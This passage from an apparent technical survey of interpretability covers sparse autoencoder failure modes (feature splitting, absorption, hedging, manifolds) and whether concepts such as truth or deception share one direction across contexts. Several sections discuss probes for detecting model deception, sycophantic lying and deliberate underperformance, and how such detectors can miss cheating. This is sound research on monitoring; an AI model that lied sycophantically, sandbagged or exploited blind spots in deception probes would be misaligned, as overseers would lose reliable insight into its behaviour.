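| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The version with near-random directions scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and the fully trained version scored 0.90.

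None of the three restricted versions matched full training on every measure. The published comparison uses the best of the three for each measure, which makes them look closer to full training than any one of them is. A direction described as "near random" can also move far towards a feature. It can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have one of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.95 with the starting point, which allows at most 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the detection score to 0.64.

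Shi and colleagues point out that the parts left free are still trained, so an encoder can learn to detect French even if the matching decoder direction is random. They also cite a narrower editing test, on a task where GPT-2 must work out which person a sentence refers to. Fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones on that test. The results therefore discredit several common scores as evidence that latents' directions are meaningful, but they don't show that the trained directions are meaningless.

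### Features that do not add up

Every sparse autoencoder assumes that an activation vector is the sum of its active features. Bushnaq gives an example in which this fails even though each feature has a direction. Suppose a network represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space of attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the network use the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use the "size" direction, which also represents the size of houses and economies. But the elephant's attributes already add up to the whole vector, so adding "elephant" as well would count everything twice.

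A dictionary could contain all 1,050 directions, but its latents could not all have the values that the network reads. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn the animal directions, because one active latent is sparser than fifty. Someone studying its latents would conclude that the network has specialised features and miss the shared ones.

One person replied that the attributes are the real features and the animals are only combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that parts of the network respond to particular combinations, and that nobody could understand those parts from a list of attributes. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a network could use both specialised and shared directions in the same layer while an autoencoder found only one kind.

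### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Few researchers now defend the strongest claim, that a dictionary lists the network's true features. Paulo and Belrose call the dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Plain probes are usually better at detecting an already named concept, so autoencoders are attractive mainly because they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

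Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The Gemma Scope paper warns that 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and kept the most reproducible ones. The resulting autoencoder was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

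Such improvements are hard to judge because some benchmarks are unreliable. Shi and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin that included an artificial dictionary with the exact directions and values for a quarter of the true features. It scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on one standard test.

Some researchers try to split the network's weights, rather than its activation vectors, into simple components, each needed on only a few inputs, as Bushnaq recommends. This could in principle find both the elephant and the size directions, because it starts from what each part of the network responds to. The largest model in the demonstrations Shi and colleagues review has about 67 million parameters.

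## Why larger sparse autoencoders find narrower features

When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activation vectors, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. They call this feature splitting. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into latents for letters, for digits and for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose split into several, including one for topology and abstract algebra and another for complex analysis.

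The network may really have these narrow features. A small dictionary would have too few latents to give each feature its own, so one latent would represent several features with similar directions. Bricken and colleagues leaned towards this view.

Alternatively, the sparsity objective may create the narrow latents. The network might have reusable features for "the" and for "complex analysis", and the autoencoder might combine them because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two.

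The network might also represent something continuous, such as a position on a circle, with each latent covering one stretch of it. A larger dictionary would then divide the same curve into shorter stretches.

Latents that split from the same parent usually have similar directions, but all three explanations predict this, so the similarity doesn't favour any one of them.

### New latents and finer latents

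Some latents in a larger dictionary are new. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

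When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

Most of the remaining latents represented information that the smaller dictionary already captured, but with fewer latents active per token. Some were close to one latent in the smaller dictionary, as in ordinary splitting. Others were close to several, as expected if the larger dictionary had combined them.

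Leask and colleagues took such combinations apart by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activation vectors. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

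This fits the idea that large dictionaries contain composite latents, but it isn't strong evidence that the network lacks the narrow features. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Shi and colleagues also point out that the method uses only the latents' directions, not what the latents do in the network. A network that can recall facts about Einstein probably needs some way to single him out. If it placed an Einstein feature close to "scientist" and "German", as toy networks do with correlated features, that feature's direction would decompose in the same way.

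### Why sparsity favours combinations

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" along perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length one. On the token "short", both features have strength 1, so the activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$.

An autoencoder with one latent for each feature rebuilds $f_1 + f_2$ exactly by setting both latents to 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with the direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ also rebuilds the vector exactly, but its penalty is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the autoencoder limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty, the combined latent reduces the number needed from 2 to 1, and the autoencoder can use the spare latent for something else.

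Merging more features reduces the sparsity penalty further. Merging $k$ perpendicular features of strength 1 into one latent reduces the L1 penalty from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$ and the number of active latents from $k$ to 1.

When one feature implies the other, merging doesn't even require an extra latent. Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can use one latent for "short" together with its S, and the other for every S-word except "short". In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues proved that an autoencoder can move towards this solution gradually without any loss of accuracy. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of the S component that has moved into the "short" latent. If latent directions have length one, the penalty on "short" is

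$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

"Deception" and "exam" are different concepts, because each can occur without the other. To separate these cases, the autoencoder would need three latents: one for deception alone, one for exams alone and one for both. A larger dictionary is more likely to have enough latents for all three.

It may even use that latent for a combination while other features are still missing. Suppose the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.2 and all features have strength 1. A latent for a combination of two features reduces the loss by about 0.107 each time the combination occurs, and a latent for a missing feature reduces it by 0.81 each time that feature occurs. The latent for the combination reduces the total loss more if the combination is more than about 7.6 times as common as the missing feature. A dictionary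 can therefore have latents for many common combinations and still lack rare features.

An autoencoder can therefore turn a composed code into a dedicated one. For example, a large dictionary may have a "blue square" latent even if the network has only separate features for colours and shapes.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder with four latents recovered the features perfectly when they were independent. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the autoencoder merged the two as predicted. Superposition wasn't the cause, because 50 dimensions left plenty of room for all four features. The broad feature's latent stayed active at about a fifth of its usual value when that feature varied in strength, because a single merged latent can't represent two strengths separately.

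Splitting can happen even when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and others drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for penalty weights up to about 7. The extra latents captured only each point's position within its cloud.

### Absorption in first-letter latents

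Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for cases like "short", where a broad latent fails to activate because a narrower latent has taken over its role. They looked for it in sparse autoencoders trained on real language models, using the first letters of words because the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for a new word.

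The researchers recorded the activation vector at the new word's token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to each probe and compared the two as classifiers.

None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries tested matched the probes. In dictionaries with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. Letter latents in dictionaries with many active latents per token found more of the words but had more false positives.

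One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of detections that are correct and the share of S-words detected, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", and a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction.

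Removing the "short" latent's contribution greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer S. Removing everything in that contribution except the component along the S direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the same S direction for "short" as for other words. Someone who studied only the latents would have mistaken this shared direction for a specialised feature.

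To measure how common this is, the researchers first had to separate it from harmless splitting. One dictionary had a latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", which together still covered the letter. The researchers therefore trained a probe on the best latent for each letter, then kept adding the next best as long as each addition raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They treated the resulting set as the latents for that letter.

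They next collected the words that the ordinary probe classified correctly but on which every latent in the set was inactive. For each word, they estimated how much removing each active latent would reduce the model's score for the right letter relative to the wrong ones. They counted the word as absorbed if:

- one latent's effect was larger than the next largest by at least 1.0
- that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe

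The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested. Most were for Gemma, with some for small Qwen and Llama models, and they included both L1 and TopK autoencoders. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues, and were higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

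The exact rates are uncertain. About one random direction in nine would pass the similarity threshold in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so the test relies mostly on the effect of removing the latent. The metric also misses cases where several latents absorb a word together or where the broad latent stays weakly active. It stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to another token. First letters are an unusually clear hierarchy, so absorption could be more or less common for a concept like deception.

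### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different distortion, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features together. The reconstruction error causes this, not the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the autoencoder has one latent for two perpendicular features, "animal" and "dog", and a fifth of the animals are dogs. If the latent points exactly along "animal", the reconstruction misses the whole "dog" component whenever there is a dog. If the latent's direction tilts towards "dog" by an angle $\theta$, the average squared error on animals is

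$$0.8\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error is lowest at about 13°, where it is 0.15 instead of 0.2. The best single latent for animals is therefore partly a dog latent, and steering with it would add a little "dog" to every animal.

The abstract of *Feature Hedging* argues that both conditions, too few latents and correlated features, almost certainly hold for language models. The paper suggests that hedging is one of the main reasons sparse autoencoders do worse than supervised methods. Shi and colleagues add that the network itself may have merged correlated features, as toy networks do when they have too few dimensions, in which case a latent that mixes those features would describe the network correctly.

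No single dictionary size avoids both problems. The same dictionary can be too small to separate rare features from others, yet large enough to absorb common ones.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, aims to get broad and narrow latents from one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 had to rebuild the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. Apart from a term for dead latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

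$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent were inactive on "short", the smallest reconstruction would have no S component, which would raise the loss. This makes absorption much less likely to lower the overall loss. Absorption can still lower it when two latents are in the same group, because the same reconstructions can use both.

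Bussmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary BatchTopK training on Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active latents per token, they found:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train than ordinary ones. Their reconstructions were slightly less accurate, but when more latents were active, the language model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the ordinary ones.

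They also gave an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its female-words latent was still active on "Lily".

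The Matryoshka dictionaries also did much better on two tests of whether removing a few latents erases one concept and leaves others intact. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin recommended against using either test after auditing benchmarks, so this result is less reliable. The audit didn't cover the absorption rate.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method reduces splitting, absorption and composite latents but doesn't eliminate them. The method could also make hedging worse, since the first 2,048 latents are a small dictionary. Chanin and colleagues used their analysis of hedging to propose an improved version.

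A more basic limitation is that Matryoshka training assumes a hierarchy. As Shi and colleagues point out, finding broad latents above narrow ones doesn't show that the network organises its features that way. A broad deception latent in a Matryoshka dictionary might have appeared because the training method rewards broad latents.

Absorption also requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. The S latent's encoder must not respond to "short", but its decoder must still add a pure S direction when the latent is active. Forcing the two directions to be the same would prevent absorption in the simple example. But the difference also helps an autoencoder reduce interference between overlapping features, so its reconstructions would probably be worse.

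### How many latents can cover one curve

A feature manifold is a set of activation vectors in which each point represents one value of a concept and nearby points represent similar values. The set usually forms a curve or surface with few dimensions. The best-known example is the circle of weekdays, which Engels and others found in several language models. Shi and colleagues report that in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activation vector that contains the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole vector.

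A network might represent the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Two numbers are enough to locate any point on the circle, but a sparse autoencoder's latents can't be negative, so it might use four, pointing up, down, left and right. Most points would then need two active latents, and the L1 penalty, averaged around the circle, would be $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. With seven latents, one for each day, every day needs only one active latent and the penalty is 1. The autoencoder would therefore tend to learn a "Tuesday" latent even if the network had no separate feature for Tuesday.

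If the concept varies continuously, the splitting can go on indefinitely. Suppose $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle and only the nearest one is active. A point midway between two latents is at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each, so the reconstruction misses a fraction $\sin^2(\pi/n)$ of its squared length:

| Latents | Range covered by each | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
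| 8 | 45° | 15% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 3.8% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.0% |

Each doubling of the dictionary halves the range of every latent and cuts the error to about a quarter. The latents would keep getting narrower as the dictionary grew, and each would be easy to describe, even though the network had only one feature.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a year, a temperature or a colour, and found that the activation vectors lay along smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation vector from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly.

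They then trained five types of autoencoder on the same layer. The autoencoders needed many more latents than each manifold had dimensions, and most of these latents were active over only part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. In principle, a few latents could instead have spanned each manifold and been active together along its whole length.

Tiling and composition can occur together, as they did in the years manifold. Some latents responded to a decade, while others responded to the last digit of the year and so were active once every ten years. A decade and a digit together identify a year, as colour and shape identify a coloured shape.

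If several latents tile one manifold, people need to interpret them as a group. Similarity of direction is a poor guide to which latents belong together, because latents for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used statistics on which latents tend to be active together and which exclude one another. This separated the latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures, which similarity of direction failed to do.

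A circle of activation vectors doesn't prove that a network has a single continuous feature. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Prieto and others in which a network compresses twelve separate but correlated features into a similar circle. They also note that GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle but answers only 8 of 49 questions about weekdays correctly. Engels and others didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the circle.

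### Blocks instead of single directions

If features can have several dimensions, an autoencoder could use units with several dimensions too. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single latents with blocks of $b$ directions. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g\,z_g$$

where the columns of $D_g$ are the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a list of $b$ values that may be negative, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. In two of their three versions, the autoencoder keeps the $k$ blocks whose lists $z_g$ are longest as vectors and sets the rest to zero. Sparsity therefore applies to the number of active blocks and not to the values inside each one. A block with two directions can represent a whole circle, and no point on it costs more than any other.

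On artificial data made of known lines, circles and other shapes, the matching block captured 93 to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for the matching latent of a TopK autoencoder.

Fel and colleagues also applied the method to DINOv3, a vision model. They compared methods by the number of bits needed to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and even blocks with 16 directions used only about three dimensions on average. This suggests that many of this model's features have more than one dimension, though it is little evidence about language models.

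In InceptionV1, individual neurons detect curves at particular angles, and latents from an earlier sparse autoencoder each cover an even narrower range of angles. A single block with 16 directions was active at every angle. Its contribution traced a closed loop, and three smooth periodic patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons all read from one curve manifold and that the separate latents result from the method.

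The network could still represent the angles as separate features. A sixteen-dimensional block can hold a separate direction for each of a dozen curve neurons, so it could cover them all whether or not the network uses them as a unit. The smooth patterns are consistent with one manifold, but neurons that respond to wide, overlapping ranges of angles would also produce them.

Features can also split between blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, made a dataset from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved, with four present in each example. Blocks of three directions recovered the features better than ordinary latents, with an average score of 0.77 against 0.36. But the autoencoder divided some features between two blocks, and which ones it divided often depended on the random seed. Changing the number of blocks didn't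 help, and when they allowed eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split.

Their remedy is to compare blocks during training. If two blocks overlap too much, only the stronger one is allowed to be active on a given example, and a block that is repeatedly stronger may eventually exclude the other permanently. This raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. Choosing the block size remains a problem. A three-dimensional block sometimes combined up to three unrelated straight-line features, and all their attempts to train blocks of different sizes together failed. In real vision models, most features were still spread over several blocks.

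### Testing the explanations on deception in exams

Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for deception, and a larger one has separate latents for deception in exams, in business letters and in fiction. If the sparsity objective created these separate latents, the larger dictionary might still have a general deception latent, but one that is inactive on deception in exams. Someone using the general latent to detect deception would then miss cheating in exams, even though the network represents it with the same direction as any other deception.

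A good first test leaves the autoencoder out. Researchers could collect honest and deceptive exams, and honest and deceptive letters, and match them for subject and style. They would then average the activation vectors in each group and calculate

$$r = (\bar{h}_{\text{deceptive exam}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest exam}}) - (\bar{h}_{\text{deceptive letter}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest letter}})$$

If the network only adds a deception direction to a direction for the setting, $r$ should be close to zero. A specialised feature for either setting would make $r$ larger.

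A large $r$ wouldn't be enough to show that the network has a specialised feature, because even random layers make combinations such as "deception and exam" approximately readable. Researchers could next remove $r$ from the activation vectors of deceptive exams and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They could also repeat the experiment on "short" with the exam latent. They would remove the component it shares with the other deception latents and the component for exams in general, then test whether the rest still affects how the model cheats. If it does, the network probably has a specialised feature. If only the shared component matters, the autoencoder probably created the narrow latent.

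To test for a manifold, they would need texts between the two settings, such as a take-home assignment, a professional licensing test and a letter to an examiner. They could also train the autoencoder again with different seeds and dictionary sizes. The explanations predict different results:

| Test | Narrow features in the network | Latents created by sparsity | One manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
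| Size of $r$ | Large | Near zero | Often large |
| Removing $r$ | Changes cheating in exams | Little effect | Changes cheating in exams |
| Intermediate texts | Exam feature present or absent | Same deception direction throughout | Deception direction changes gradually |
| New seeds | Same boundaries between latents | Same common combinations | Boundaries move |
| Weaker sparsity pressure | Narrow latents remain | Broad latent becomes active on exams | Fewer, broader latents overlap |

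The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because they also depend on how well the training works. Adding a Matryoshka dictionary would be useful, but a broad latent in it could result from the nested objective.

On a curved manifold, a straight line from the average activation vector for deceptive exams to the average for deceptive letters passes through vectors that the network may never produce. If steering along that line failed, researchers would need to try a path through the activation vectors of intermediate texts before ruling out a manifold.

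## Whether one concept has one direction in every context

Researchers rely on three kinds of evidence that a concept has one direction in every context: a probe trained in one context works in another, removing the direction removes the concept everywhere, and steering with it works everywhere.

### Why no single test is enough

As with the deception probes, a probe can work in a new context because the prompts share a template, or fail because training settled on a narrower direction. Absorption can cause similar gaps in a latent's coverage.

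Removing a direction can stop deception even if that direction represents something else. To mislead someone, a model probably has to represent what that person believes, so a model that lost the direction for those beliefs would deceive less in both exams and letters. The test can also miss a shared direction, because the network may have another way to produce the same behaviour or may rebuild the direction in a later layer.

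Steering shows how a network responds to a direction, but not whether the network normally uses it. Strong enough steering produces activation vectors unlike any that come from real text. Steering along a direction for general hostility might also make a model lie in every context, while changing much of its other behaviour.

### The joint-probe trap

All three tests are weaker still if the direction comes from several contexts at once. Suppose a network represents deception in exams along $u_1$ and deception in letters along $u_2$. The two directions have length one and are at right angles, so nothing is shared. A researcher who trains one probe on both contexts will get roughly

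$$w = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Deceptive exams then outscore honest ones by $u_1 \cdot w = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and the same is true of letters. If the noise in the readings has a standard deviation of ⅓, a probe trained on exams alone has an AUC of 0.98 on exams, and the joint probe has an AUC of 0.93 on both exams and letters. Halving the standard deviation raises the joint probe's AUC to 0.999. The joint probe looks like a general deception detector, although the network has no general deception direction.

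Removing or adding $w$ also affects both contexts, because $w$ contains part of each direction:

| Measurement | One shared direction | Two perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on letters, probe trained on exams | 1 | 0 |
| Margin on each context, probe trained on both | 1 | 0.71 |
| Separation left in each context after removing the joint direction | 0 | 0.71 |
| Change in each context's own reading after adding the joint direction | 1 | 0.71 |

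The safest approach is therefore to find the direction in one context and test it in the others. The joint margin for $k$ perpendicular directions is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so it shrinks slowly as contexts are added and is still 0.32 for ten.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of this question, using truthfulness as the concept. Some earlier researchers had found probes for truth that worked on many subjects, and others had found probes that failed when the subject or the phrasing changed. Ying and colleagues proposed that both groups were right, because a model has truth directions at every level of generality. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

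They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "a triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as an inference from two premises
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, in which the model judges whether an action was wrong

A language model generated about 1,200 statements for each kind except the ethical one, which came from an existing dataset.

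Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out what it believed, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its own answer to the user's. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so they labelled the true ones as lies. Three existing tests covered insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

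#### Transfer and joint training

The main experiments used the residual stream of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which is worse than guessing. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

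The transfer among the five kinds of truth is strong evidence of a shared direction, because each probe learned from only one kind. The transfer could still come from a common cue in the generated statements, though the researchers varied how they made statements false to reduce that risk.

The joint probe's success on the two kinds of lying is much weaker evidence of a shared direction. Perpendicular directions would make probes fail in pairwise transfer and succeed in joint training, but so would a shared direction that the single-dataset probes had missed. Training on every dataset except one and testing on the omitted one would help to separate these explanations, since a probe that combines dataset-specific directions should fail there. Ying and colleagues cite similar earlier work, in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets carried over to new tasks.

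The datasets also complicate what "one concept" means. Truth and honesty are different concepts in the inverted dataset. Its labels are reversed, so the probe would fail even if the model represented "this statement is false" in the usual way. In the sycophancy dataset, the lies and the honest answers both agree with the user. They differ in whether the user's answer matches the model's original belief, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the user is wrong.

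To explain the pattern of transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions using a version of cosine similarity that takes the spread of the data into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, and this version explained 98%. The reason for the improvement is that activation vectors vary mostly along a hundred or so of the 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their scores. But the quantity is also simply the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one of them was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect, the other will do well to the extent that their scores agree. The 98% is therefore a good reason to stop using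 ordinary cosine similarity to compare probes, but it adds little to the evidence for a spectrum.

#### Removing the general directions

Ying and colleagues next trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the activation vectors, trained another, and repeated this until they had five mutually perpendicular directions. All five worked well in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these five directions and others shared by some domains, they still found directions that were accurate in a single domain and mostly near chance in the rest.

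Finding domain-specific directions after removing an apparently shared one doesn't rule out that the shared direction was only a mixture of them. If ten domains each had one direction, all perpendicular to one another, removing the mixture would leave ten slightly altered directions, each useful in its own domain and nearly useless in the others.

The five general directions that Ying and colleagues found are harder to explain as mixtures of specific directions. In the example of exams and letters, removing $w$ leaves only $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, along which deceptive exams score higher than honest ones and deceptive letters score lower, so no second direction works for both. The same holds for any number of contexts if each has one direction, perpendicular to the others, and the noise is equal in all directions. The simplest version of the trap therefore predicts only one general direction.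 Several specific directions per domain could still produce five mixtures, and because real noise is uneven, removing a direction can leave information behind. The result is evidence of some real sharing, but not proof.

They also used a different method, LEACE, to erase everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, and then retrained probes on the others. These probes remained perfect on their own data, but transferred to only some of the other kinds of truth, and which ones depended on what had been erased. A single truth direction would not produce this pattern. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to the results, most of the capacity went to subspaces common to three to six domains. However, the fit penalises total capacity and counts a subspace once however many domains use it, so the method favours shared subspaces.

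#### Steering and post-training

For steering, Ying and colleagues switched to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about a thousand factual questions. They compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a domain-specific direction raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Adding the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07 on average, which reduced those odds by about 7%. Both effects were larger, at about 0.10, on questions where the model was already confident. The domain-specific directions worked mostly by making the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

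The researchers suggest that a probe may find general directions "as superpositions of domain-specific ones", with only the specific ones affecting the output. This is the joint-probe trap, but the steering results don't confirm it either. If the general direction were an equal mixture of directions that each help with factual questions, it should also help, but it did harm. The sycophancy direction did even more harm, so the general direction may have contained a lot of it. The effects are also small, and factual questions test only one of the contexts in which a general direction should work.

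Finally, they compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama models. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. The AUC also fell for two Qwen models, but only when the probes had stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. Post-training therefore seems to make a partly shared representation less shared, but comparing probes can't establish whether this contributes to sycophantic behaviour.

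There is good evidence for a truth direction common to the five kinds of statement. The evidence that the same direction also covers sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying comes almost entirely from joint training. The spectrum reasonably describes what probes can read from the activation vectors, but it's still unclear how much of it the network uses.

### The same concept in several languages

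Translation offers a cleaner test, because it changes nearly all the words while keeping most of the meaning. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same latents for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. They activated a latent for largeness, and other parts of the model then produced the word in the language of the question. The proportion of latents shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

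A probe trained on several languages can find one direction that works for all of them even if the network uses a different direction for each. A latent that is active in several languages is less likely to mislead in this way. If "small" had perpendicular directions in English and French, a latent halfway between them would miss half the squared length of each, so an autoencoder with spare latents would do better by using two. A small autoencoder might still merge the two directions, and a large one might split a direction that the network shares, so the number of shared latents depends partly on the autoencoder's size. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

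*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) provides causal evidence of a shared direction. In two 8-billion-parameter models, activating a single latent for the plural made the model predict plural verbs in different languages. If two languages had separate plural directions at right angles to each other, activating a latent aligned with one direction would not have this effect in both languages. However, grammatical number is a simple concept, and a model that shares it across languages may not share a concept like deception.

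Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages to examine whether sharing depends on training mostly on English text, which could lead a model to translate everything into English internally. The models used very similar latents across languages, followed by processing specific to the output language.

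How much a model shares between languages is much less certain than whether it shares anything. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared five models and found that a Gemma model shared about 90% of its latents between languages, while some others shared far fewer. Many of the most consistently shared latents marked features such as the end of an answer or the phrase that introduces it. These regularities are real, but they have more to do with the structure of an answer than with a universal representation of meaning.

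At the other extreme, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified only 503 shared latents among 2 million in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, or about 0.025%. Its method selects latents associated with particular languages, so it would probably miss a latent for "small" that was equally active in all of them. Suppressing the latents common to all 15 languages worsened predictions by similar amounts in each language, so those few latents have a broad function.

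The two percentages measure different things, and neither is the fraction of a model's concepts that have one direction. The trend with model size doesn't measure that fraction either. Larger models may organise concepts more abstractly, but they are also usually better at languages other than English, and a model that performs poorly in French has fewer French concepts to share with English. Comparing models on concepts that each handles equally well in both languages would be more informative.

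### Latents active on most tokens

Some latents, called dense latents, are active on most tokens, whatever the text is about. They look like the broadest features.

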